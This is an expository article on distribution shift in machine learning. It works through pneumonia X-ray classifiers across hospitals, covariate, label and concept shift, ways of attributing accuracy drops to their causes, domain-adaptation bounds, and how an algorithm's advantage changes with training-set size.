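# Distribution shift and the relative value of algorithms and data

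## Background: learners, training data and deployment

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a machine-learning system's training examples come from and the distribution of the cases it meets in use. A system that does well on cases like its training examples often does worse after such a shift. How much worse depends partly on the learning algorithm and partly on the training data, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Most of the terms used in this debate come from statistics.

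### A classifier that changes hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from hospitals not included in the training data. The images came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network run by Indiana University.

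For the network trained only on Mount Sinai data, the training set $D$ holds the X-rays of 70% of Mount Sinai's patients, each with a label that says whether the patient's report mentioned pneumonia. The other patients' X-rays were used for tuning and testing. The learning algorithm $A$ is the whole procedure that turns $D$ into a predictor. It consists of a standard image-recognition architecture called DenseNet-121, an objective that penalises wrong probabilities, and an optimiser that adjusts the network's weights to lower the penalty. The resulting predictor, $A(D)$, is a fixed function that takes an X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia.

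People call both $A$ and $A(D)$ "the model", so they are easy to confuse. Replacing $D$ with another hospital's X-rays changes the function $A(D)$ but not the algorithm $A$. The line between algorithm and data is also partly a matter of convention. This network started from weights already fitted to a large collection of ordinary photographs, and that data counts as part of $A$.

Each hospital is a domain, meaning a setting with its own distribution of cases. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) formally defines a domain as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and a probability distribution over them. The three hospitals have the same possible inputs and outputs but different distributions. A new MRI scanner in the same building also creates a new domain, because it produces different images.

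The classifier reached an AUC of 0.802 on new patients at Mount Sinai. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the classifier gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it, and random guessing gives 0.5. The same classifier reached 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its gap from Mount Sinai could be due to chance. Classifiers newer than the 2018 networks can have the same problem. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC was 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution.

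### Risk, accuracy and the common distribution

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the deployment distribution. A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ puts a number on how bad the prediction $h(x)$ is when the truth is $y$. The risk of a predictor $h$ is its expected loss:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. A predictor's risk depends on the distribution, which the subscript specifies, and $R_Q(h)$ can be quite different from $R_P(h)$. In-distribution accuracy is measured on fresh cases from $P$, and out-of-distribution accuracy on cases from any other distribution.

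Computing $R_P(h)$ exactly would require the whole of $P$, which nobody has. Training instead uses the empirical risk, the average loss over the $n$ examples in $D$.

Accuracy can mislead when one label is rare. Zech and colleagues reported pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. A model that always predicts "no pneumonia" would therefore have an accuracy of 65.8% at Mount Sinai and 98.8% at the NIH (calculated from those two figures). This is one reason to prefer AUC when a label is rare, and to check which measure was used for any claim that a system continued to perform well or failed.

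Using empirical risk in place of true risk assumes that the training examples and later cases are independent draws from one distribution. Statisticians call such draws "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Independence fails if, for example, one X-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set. This is a good reason to split by patient, as Zech and colleagues did for Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the i.i.d. assumption holds, the empirical risk of any fixed predictor converges to its true risk as $n$ grows, by the law of large numbers. Under distribution shift, the training examples and later cases are not identically distributed.

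### What a held-out test set measures

The usual check on a predictor is a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. The fraction of mistakes on it can be a very good estimate of $R_P(h)$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) bounds the standard deviation of this estimate by $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ for $n$ test examples, and calculates that about 10,000 examples are needed to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

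That precision concerns only $P$, because the calculation doesn't involve the deployment distribution. The standard guarantees rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its expected value. As Kouw and Loog point out, the inequality has no bearing on the risk under a different distribution.

The textbook's extreme case shows why a cleverer statistic would not help. A classifier of cats and dogs could be deployed in either of two futures. In the first, $Q$ equals $P$. In the second, the pictures are the same, but everyone has swapped the words "cat" and "dog". A predictor with 95% accuracy in the first future would have 5% accuracy in the second (invented figures). The test set dates from before either future and is identical in both, so no statistic computed from it can distinguish them. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of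 $R_P(h)$.

A milder version of the word swap is more worrying in practice, since nobody expects the words themselves to swap. Suppose two predictors agree on every X-ray that Mount Sinai could produce but disagree on some that only the NIH could. They tie on every possible Mount Sinai test set, yet one may be much worse at the NIH. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. Such predictors can behave very differently in deployment. It is less clear how often this causes problems. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, supplies a validation set from other domains so that researchers can choose between predictors using something other than $P$. On most of its datasets, the scores varied about as much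 out of distribution as in distribution.

The usual way of making a test set adds to the false comfort. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, separate testing from deployment for this reason. Someone shuffles one dataset and cuts it in two, and the shuffle itself gives both parts the same distribution. In deployment, moreover, the true labels are usually missing when the predictor does its work, so a rise in the error rate can go unseen for some time. (A test set also loses its worth when researchers consult it over and over. That is a separate problem, and it would arise with no shift at all.)

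### Three kinds of shift

If $Q$ may differ from $P$ in any way whatever, training data are useless. Something has to carry over. To say what, researchers split the joint distribution of inputs and labels into factors, which they can do in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

In the first version, we draw an X-ray at random and then a diagnosis given that X-ray. In the second, we draw a diagnosis and then an X-ray from those with that diagnosis. Each kind of shift is an assumption about which factor changes.

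Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$. Kouw and Loog's example is a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. A researcher who stands in the main square meets mostly people who live in the crowded centre, and most of them say yes. The sample has too many central addresses, but people at any given address answer as they always would.

In label shift, also called prior shift or target shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. For example, when a factory adopts a better maintenance policy, its machines break down less often, but a broken machine still gives off the same sensor readings.

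Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. For example, Americans in different regions have different names for the same soft drink, so a system that learned the name in one region gets it wrong in another. Kouw and Loog use the term only when $p(x)$ stays fixed, as does *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) also uses it for a change in $p(x \mid y)$ with $p(y)$ fixed. On any of these definitions, concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to repair, because $p(y \mid x)$ is what a supervised learner estimates. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to it requires labelled examples from the new domain.

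The kinds of distribution shift overlap. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, that by January flags 5% of patients. An outbreak is a textbook label shift, because more people are ill but the illness looks the same. Suppose the only input is whether the patient coughs, and that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of everyone else cough (invented figures). A patient with a cough then has a 0.8% chance of pneumonia when the prevalence is 0.1%, and a 30% chance when it is 5%. Because $p(y \mid x)$ changes, the outbreak is also a concept shift, at least under definitions that don't require a fixed $p(x)$.

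When the input fully determines the label, label shift is also covariate shift. For example, a clear photograph leaves no doubt whether the animal is a cat or a dog, so $p(y \mid x)$ is always 0 or 1, and a rise in the share of dogs does not change it.

Real cases can involve several kinds of shift at once. The prevalence of pneumonia differs almost thirtyfold between Mount Sinai and the NIH, which suggests label shift. The average age is 63 at one and 47 at the other, which suggests covariate shift. Different text-reading programs labeled the two datasets, so the same X-ray might have counted as pneumonia at one and not at the other, which would be concept shift. The difference in prevalence alone cannot explain a change in a fixed predictor's AUC, because AUC compares a random patient with pneumonia to a random patient without it, and pure label shift leaves the mix of patients within each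 group unchanged.

Theorists have begun to study combinations of different kinds of shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies shifts in which $q(x,y) = p(x,y)\,a(x)\,b(y)$ for some functions $a$ and $b$. Any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form, but a change in how people assign labels does not always have it.

### Coverage

All of this assumes that the training data include cases similar to those in deployment. Coverage is how much of the deployment distribution the training data represent. Tasche formally states the minimum coverage as the assumption that any event with positive probability under $Q$ also has positive probability under $P$. He calls this assumption "rather strong".

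Gruber and colleagues imagine a photographer who trains a classifier on pictures of animals in European cities, plus a few elephants and giraffes from a zoo, and then uses it on pictures from a safari. A picture of an elephant has the same label in both places, so with unlimited data the classifier would be reliable on elephants, but with a limited number of zoo pictures it will not be. The training set has no zebras at all, so more pictures from the same sources would never help with them. Collecting more of the same data can therefore fix thin coverage, but not a complete lack of coverage.

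The three-way scheme also has a problem when the training distribution $P$ doesn't cover some deployment inputs. If $P$ includes no pictures of zebras, $p(y \mid x)$ is undefined under $P$ for such a picture, so we can't determine whether it has changed. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) raises this objection to the existing definitions. It instead matches training inputs with deployment inputs so as to minimize the total distance between them, then compares the labels within each pair. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) develops this method further.

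### The value of an algorithm

How good is $A$? The notation here follows Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, who write $v_A(D)$ for the performance of the predictor $A(D)$ on test data, by whatever measure the user prefers. They compare $A$ with a baseline algorithm $B$, which is an existing method that anyone could have used instead. The basic definition of an algorithm's value is the difference

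$$v_A(D) - v_B(D).$$

A developer who copies $B$ and renames it creates a value of zero, as one would want. Yona and colleagues observe that many machine-learning papers report this gap on a standard dataset and credit all of it to $A$.

An algorithm's value also depends on the rival algorithm, the data regime and the test distribution, though the usual notation shows only the first two. The rival matters because a weak one, such as random guessing, makes any method look good. The data regime is the amount, quality and source of the training data. As $D$ grows, each algorithm follows its own learning curve of performance against training-set size, so the gap between two algorithms can change with size. Yona and colleagues therefore average the gap over training subsets of every size, using a version of the Shapley value from game theory. With the test distribution $Q$ included, the value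 of $A$ relative to $B$ is $v_A(D; Q) - v_B(D; Q)$.

An invented example shows how much the third argument can matter. Let $D$ contain only X-rays from a home hospital, and let $D'$ be a training set of the same size in which half the X-rays come from a second hospital. The entries are accuracies in per cent.

| Predictor | Scored at the home hospital | Scored at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
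| $A$ trained on $D$ | 92 | 80 |
| $B$ trained on $D$ | 89 | 82 |
| $A$ trained on $D'$ | 91 | 90 |
| $B$ trained on $D'$ | 88 | 86 |

With $D$ as the training set, $A$ scores 3 points higher than $B$ at home but 2 points lower at the second hospital; with $D'$, it scores 3 points higher at home and 4 points higher at the second hospital. Moving from $D$ to $D'$ lowers $A$'s score by 1 point at home and raises it by 10 at the second hospital, where $B$ gains only 4. A researcher who saw only the table's home column would choose $A$ and see no reason to obtain $D'$.

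The figures above were chosen to illustrate a possibility, and whether real algorithms and datasets behave this way is an empirical matter. The question is how the value of a better algorithm and the value of better data each change when the scoring distribution changes from $P$ to $Q$.

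## Why accuracy falls in a new domain

Before asking how a new domain changes the gap between two algorithms, it helps to know why a single fixed predictor does worse there. Sort the cases into types, such as age groups or scanner models. Let $p(t)$ be the share of type $t$ in the training distribution and $e_P(t)$ the predictor's error rate on that type, and let $q(t)$ and $e_Q(t)$ be the same quantities in deployment. With a loss of 1 for each mistake,

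$$R_P(h) = \sum_t p(t)\,e_P(t), \qquad R_Q(h) = \sum_t q(t)\,e_Q(t).$$

The error can rise because the predictor encounters more of the types it handles badly, handles some type worse than before, or encounters types that were not in the training data.

### Rare cases become common

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of type-1 cases and 30% of type-2 cases (invented figures). If 90% of cases are type 1, its error rate is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 30 = 7.5\%$. If the mix changes to 50/50, the error rate more than doubles to 17.5%, although the classifier is as accurate on each type as before. A change in the mix can also lower the error rate. If 99% of cases were type 1, it would be 5.25%.

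*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) produced a shift of this kind with American census data. The task was to predict whether a person has a job, which should be easier for people aged 25 or under, since most of them are still in school. A model trained on a sample with too many young people was 69% accurate on the general population, about 7 points lower than on the training distribution. The sample did contain older people, and a new model fitted to a reweighted version reached 80%.

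A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the predictor is wrong for its new domain. Type-2 cases might just be hard, and then no predictor would do much better on the 50/50 mix. To tell these situations apart, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, use a quantity they call relative regret:

$$\frac{R_Q(h_P)}{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_Q(h)} - 1.$$

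Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a class of predictors, $h_P$ is the one with the lowest error on $P$, and the denominator is the lowest error any of them can reach on $Q$. If the lowest reachable error on the 50/50 mix were 17%, the relative regret of the classifier above would be only 3%. Liu and colleagues computed relative regret for five popular tabular comparisons, in which a model is trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest (white men and non-white women, for example). The regret was small in all five, so training on the smallest group instead would have lowered the error there only slightly.

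### The base rate of the labels changes

The types can also be the labels themselves. Suppose a detector misses 20% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones (invented figures again). Under pure label shift, those two rates stay fixed, but the overall error rate rises from 5.15% when 1% of patients are sick to 9.5% when 30% are.

Whether the detector got worse depends on what its users want from it. When prevalence rises from 1% to 30%, the share of flagged patients who are sick rises from 14% to 87%. A doctor who acts on flags would therefore say the detector had improved, although an auditor who counts mistakes would say it had got worse.

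Some of the extra mistakes are avoidable. An algorithm trained where illness is rare flags people only on strong evidence, because most flags on weak evidence would be wrong there. That threshold is too strict in an outbreak. Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct it without learning anything more about the signs of illness.

A change in the base rate alone does not affect a fixed predictor's AUC, so something else about the X-rays or their labels must have lowered the Mount Sinai classifier's AUC at the NIH.

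### A spurious feature stops predicting

One possible cause is the style of the images. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions and the Tradeoff Between Stability* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a hospital whose departments have their own equipment and protocols, so their X-rays differ in orientation, colouring and printed text. Pneumonia is also more common in some departments than in others. If nobody records the department, an algorithm can learn to predict pneumonia partly from the style of the image. Its predictions then become unreliable in a new department, or in the same one after the department buys a new machine.

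Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a model that learned to predict death from pneumonia using data on hospitalised patients. It learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in those data did die less often, because the hospital was more likely to send them directly to intensive care. But the original study was meant to help decide whom to admit. A model that rates asthmatics as low-risk would be dangerous for that decision, because the patients have not yet received this care.

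*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a toy model of why accuracy falls in a new domain. The input has a core feature, whose sign always equals the label, and a spurious feature, which agrees with the label with a probability that varies by domain. As an invented example, suppose the agreement is 95% in training and the predictor uses only the spurious feature. It is then wrong on 5% of training cases, on 50% of cases in a domain where the spurious feature is pure noise, and on 90% where the agreement drops to 10%.

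An algorithm can rely on the spurious feature even when the core feature is perfect. Zhao suggests this is because the spurious feature may be easier to learn. A held-out test set won't reveal this reliance, since the spurious feature predicts just as well there. Adding training domains won't reveal it either if the two features agree equally often in all of them.

Zhao's example is hard to place among the three kinds of shift. It is a covariate shift, because the label is always the sign of the core feature and so $p(y \mid x)$ never changes. But for a predictor that uses only the spurious feature, the relation between its input and the label does change, as in a concept shift. This affects how much of the blame belongs to the algorithm rather than the data, because a different algorithm could have used the core feature in the same training set and lost no accuracy.

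### The relation of label to input changes

When $p(y \mid x)$ changes for the full input, no choice of features within the training set helps. Cai and colleagues list some causes: changes in measurement error, in how people behave, and in the distribution of unrecorded variables.

An unrecorded variable can produce concept shift even if the underlying process hasn't changed. Suppose a census table doesn't record education, and that among people with identical records, 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates have jobs in every state. In a state where 20% of these people are graduates, 48% of them have jobs, so the best guess is "not employed". In a state where 60% are graduates, 64% have jobs, so the best guess is "employed".

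Cai and colleagues created this situation with real census data. They removed the education column, trained a model on West Virginia and tested it on Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. When they restored the column and retrained the model, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. The asthma case is similar. According to Subbaswamy and colleagues, a model that also had data on who went to intensive care could make predictions that don't depend on the admission policy.

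A change in what the label means is harder to correct for. For example, two hospitals' text-reading programs may apply different labeling rules, and more measurements of the patient will not show which rule the new hospital follows.

### Inputs that training never covered

Zhao gives a short proof that no guarantee is possible for inputs outside the training distribution. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that never occur under $P$ but do occur under $Q$. Suppose two worlds have the same labels outside $A$ and opposite labels inside it. The training data are identical in both, so a learner that sees only training data returns the same predictor in both. Each of its predictions on $A$ is wrong in one of the two worlds, so in at least one world it errs on at least half of $A$. If 20% of deployment cases fall in $A$, these errors add at least 10 percentage points to the error rate in that world.

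This result concerns guarantees, so a predictor may still do well on unfamiliar inputs if the pattern it learned happens to hold for them. Cai and colleagues trained a census model only on people aged 25 or under. Its accuracy was about 66% on the general population, about 17 percentage points lower than on young people. A new model fitted to more samples from all ages reached 73%.

Very broad training data make such gaps rarer but do not eliminate them. Zhao notes that a language model trained on many sources will still encounter new laws, prompt styles and software tools once people start using it.

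### Splitting a fall between its causes

Real shifts usually combine several of these mechanisms, and there may be no unique answer to how much of the fall each one caused, even with perfect information. The classifier discussed earlier errs on 5% of type-1 cases and 30% of type-2 cases. Suppose the mix changes from 90/10 to 50/50 and a concept shift raises the error on type-2 cases to 40%. The table gives the overall error rate with neither change, with each one alone, and with both.

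| | Type-2 error 30% | Type-2 error 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 mix | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| 50/50 mix | 17.5% | 22.5% |

The total rise is 15 points. If we change the mix first, the mix accounts for 10 points (7.5 to 17.5) and the concept shift for the remaining 5. If we change the concept first, the concept shift accounts for only 1 point (7.5 to 8.5) and the mix for 14.

The two orders give different results because 4 of the 15 points are lost only when both changes occur. An extra 10% error on type-2 cases lowers accuracy by 1 point when they are a tenth of the total and by 5 points when they are half. Each order attributes the extra 4 points to whichever change comes second. Averaging the two orders splits those points equally, so 12 points are attributed to the mix and 3 to the concept shift. This average is again the Shapley value, applied here to causes instead of training examples.

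Someone who wants to repair the system may instead want to know how much each repair would help on its own. Undoing only the concept shift would lower the error from 22.5% to 17.5%, a gain of 5 points. Undoing only the change of mix would lower it to 8.5%, a gain of 14 points. These gains add up to 19 points, more than the whole fall in accuracy, because either repair removes the 4 shared points, so the sum counts them twice.

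### Attributing real falls to kinds of shift

With real data there is a further obstacle. To see whether the relation of label to input has changed, one has to compare the predictor's errors on the same inputs in both domains, and some inputs occur in only one of them. Cai and colleagues get around this by making the comparison on a shared distribution $S$ of inputs that are reasonably common in both:

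$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

$S$ can't be sampled directly, but it can be approximated by weighting cases from both domains. A second classifier is trained to guess, from the input alone, which domain a case came from. If the samples from the two domains are equally large, each training case is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment case by the estimated probability that it came from training. Cases that the classifier can confidently place in their own domain therefore count for little.

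Let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be the predictor's expected loss on input $x$ under each domain's labels. The rise in risk then splits into three terms:

$$R_Q - R_P = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{harder shared inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{thinly covered inputs}}.$$

For the two-type example, with the type as the input, this formula gives 2.6, 2.1 and 10.3 points (calculated from the invented figures). The concept shift gets 2.1 points, compared with 5, 1 and 3 above. Choosing $S$ settles the order, but that choice is a convention.

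The next table has the results of Cai and colleagues in percentage points. The totals are sums of the three terms.

| Training and deployment data | Harder shared inputs | Changed relation | Thinly covered inputs | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education withheld | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Only ages up to 25, to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Too many aged up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
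| Satellite images, before 2013 to 2016 and later | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

The researchers created the shift in the three census cases, so they knew which kind it was, and the largest term is of that kind each time. The division between the two covariate terms is less reliable. In the third row, most of the fall in accuracy counts as thinly covered inputs even though the training data included people of all ages, and Cai and colleagues concede that this division can be somewhat arbitrary.

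The satellite images come from the WILDS collection, and the task is to classify how people use a piece of land or a building. The later images also come from a different mix of regions. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, and almost none of the drop came from a change in how the label relates to the features the network had learned.

Tables of data about people seem to behave differently. Liu and colleagues applied this method to five tabular datasets, from the US census and from traffic records, with shifts between places or years. They looked at 169 pairs of training and deployment domains in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall, according to their detailed results (their introduction puts the share at 80%). They single out seven shifts to show the range:

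| Task | Shift | Fall in points | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
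| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by resampling Californians by age, because they wanted a strong covariate shift and their natural data had few.

They suspect concept shift is so common here because the tables are missing columns. Someone's income, for example, depends on the local economy, which the table doesn't describe. A photograph or a sentence usually contains most of what a person would need to label it. The satellite result fits this explanation, but it comes from a single dataset. The 87.2% figure covers only the 169 pairs with large falls, so it is weak evidence about mild shifts. Those pairs also come from only seven settings, so they are far from 169 independent pieces of evidence.

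An attribution also depends on the predictor, because $r_P$ and $r_Q$ are that predictor's losses. For each pair, Liu and colleagues used the best version of XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees. A different algorithm could produce a different attribution for the same shift.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

All of these attributions need labelled cases from the deployment domain. Someone who is deciding whether to deploy a predictor often has only unlabelled ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what can be said in that situation. Their best-known result concerns problems with two labels. For every predictor $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$,

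$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The term $R_P(h)$ is the error on the training distribution, which a held-out test set estimates well.

The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence measures how different the inputs of the two domains are, as far as predictors in $\mathcal{H}$ can tell. For any two predictors $f$ and $g$ in the class, find how often they disagree in each domain and take the difference. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs:

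$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = \sup_{f,\,g \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl| \Pr_Q[f(x) \neq g(x)] - \Pr_P[f(x) \neq g(x)] \bigr|.$$

Labels don't appear in this formula, so unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to estimate it in principle.

Finally, $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best joint predictor, $\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)]$. If $\lambda$ is large, no predictor in the class does well in both domains, and low error in training is no guarantee of low error in deployment.

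To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint predictor. Wherever $h$ is wrong in deployment, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q[h \neq h^*]$. The probability that they disagree under $Q$ exceeds the probability under $P$ by at most half the divergence. Under $P$, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $\Pr_P[h \neq h^*] \le R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with $\lambda = R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*)$.

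$\lambda$ contains a deployment error, $R_Q(h^*)$, which one cannot compute without labels. In the example of the swapped words "cat" and "dog", suppose the best predictor in the class errs on 5% of training pictures. If the words keep their meaning, $\lambda$ is 0.10. If everyone swaps them, any predictor with error $e$ before the swap has error $1-e$ after it, so $\lambda$ is exactly 1. The unlabelled pictures are the same in both cases, and the divergence is zero. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled deployment data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a predictor from elsewhere. In their experiments, they assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible.

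The bound is also loose. If the best predictor errs on 5% of cases and the two domains are identical, the bound on its error in the new domain is 15%, because $\lambda$ counts its error twice. The divergence also loosens the bound. As *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) explains, it depends on the pair of predictors whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two domains, and that pair need not include the predictor in use or the best joint one.

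Estimating the divergence from samples costs still more. With $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the bound gains a further term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the class and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, with linear classifiers for which $d$ is 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With 5,000 reviews and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 9.7 (calculated from the formula), while an error rate can never exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews. They left the term out of their approximation.

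A loose upper bound on error is a poor guide to how far accuracy will actually fall. If the bound is 60%, the true error could be 55% or 8%, and it could be lower than in training. Loose bounds also can't rank domains reliably, since a domain with a bound of 40% may have a higher error than one with a bound of 60%. Ben-David and colleagues didn't offer their plotted values as estimates of the true error. When they used clothing reviews as the deployment domain, the distance from book or DVD reviews was by itself above one half.

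The general pattern did hold up, with higher error on products whose reviews were more distant from clothing reviews. The rough measure of distance was how easily a linear classifier could tell the two sets of reviews apart. A small $\lambda$ was plausible here because words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product.

The bound also suggests reducing the divergence by learning features that look alike in both domains. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a smaller divergence may not be enough if no predictor does well in both domains, and Zhao adds that forcing the features to match can itself increase $\lambda$.

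Cai and colleagues observed something similar when they tested a domain-adversarial neural network on the satellite images. This kind of network uses unlabelled deployment images to learn features that don't reveal which domain an image came from. The two covariate terms together fell from 7.4 points with the ordinary network to 1.7 with the adversarial one, as intended. But the changed-relation term rose from zero to 5.3 points, even though the images and their labels were the same for both networks. The adversarial network was no more accurate on the later images.

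## How an algorithm's value depends on the amount of data

An algorithm's value over a baseline depends on the number of training examples even when nothing shifts, and the learning curves of the two algorithms show how. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define a learning curve as the expected risk over all training sets of size $n$:

$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim P^n}\,[R_P(A(D))].$$

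The definition averages over training sets because one lucky sample can make an algorithm look much better than it usually is. In practice, researchers train on random subsets of a dataset, test on held-out examples, and average the results over many repetitions. Ideally they also retune the algorithm's settings for each training set size, since the best settings for 100 examples can be poor for 100,000.

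The value of $A$ over a baseline $B$ at size $n$ is then the vertical distance between their curves, $\bar{R}_n(B) - \bar{R}_n(A)$. If the curves cross, the value changes sign, and detecting this requires comparing the algorithms at more than one size.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of predictors that $A$ can return, $h_{\mathcal{H}}$ the best of them on $P$, and $R^*$ the lowest risk that any predictor at all could reach. The learning curve splits into three parts:

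$$\bar{R}_n(A) = R^* + \underbrace{R_P(h_{\mathcal{H}}) - R^*}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\bar{R}_n(A) - R_P(h_{\mathcal{H}})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Approximation error arises when the class is too narrow. If the true boundary between two labels is curved and the algorithm can only draw straight lines, it will misclassify some cases however many examples it has. Estimation error arises because the algorithm must choose from the class using a finite sample. It shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, provided the algorithm would find $h_{\mathcal{H}}$ with unlimited data. The curve therefore falls towards $R^*$ plus the approximation error.

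A few dozen examples may be enough to place a straight line well, but they are rarely enough to place an arbitrary curve, because many curves fit the same points and most of them are wrong elsewhere. The restrictive algorithm therefore gets close to its minimum error quickly. The flexible one starts with a higher error but has a lower minimum, so it overtakes the restrictive algorithm once there is enough data. If the true boundary is straight, though, the flexible algorithm never gets ahead, because its minimum error is no lower.

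### A crossing with and without a shift

Here is an invented example with numbers. A flexible and a simple algorithm have these error rates on fresh cases from the training distribution:

$$\text{flexible: } 0.05 + \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{simple: } 0.12 + \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The constants are the floors and the other terms are the estimation errors. The flexible algorithm's floor is 7 percentage points lower, but its estimation error is larger by $2.1/\sqrt{n}$. The curves cross where this extra error equals 0.07, which gives $\sqrt{n} = 30$ and $n = 900$. With 100 examples, the flexible algorithm errs on 35% of cases and the simple one on 21%. With 10,000 examples, the flexible algorithm errs on 8% and the simple one on 12.9%.

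Now suppose that both predictors go to a new domain, where the flexible one's error rises by 0.10 and the simple one's by 0.04. Perhaps the flexible algorithm learned to use the style of the X-rays, which the simple one could not represent. The error rates in deployment are

$$\text{flexible: } 0.15 + \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{simple: } 0.16 + \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The gap between the floors has shrunk from 7 points to 1, but the handicap in estimation is unchanged at any given $n$. The handicap at the crossing must therefore be a seventh of what it was. Since the handicap is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, that takes 49 times as much data, and the crossing moves from 900 examples to 44,100.

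| Training examples | Flexible, training domain | Simple, training domain | Flexible, new domain | Simple, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.0% | 21.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| 900 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 19.0% |
| 10,000 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| 44,100 | 6.4% | 12.4% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3% | 12.1% | 15.3% | 16.1% |

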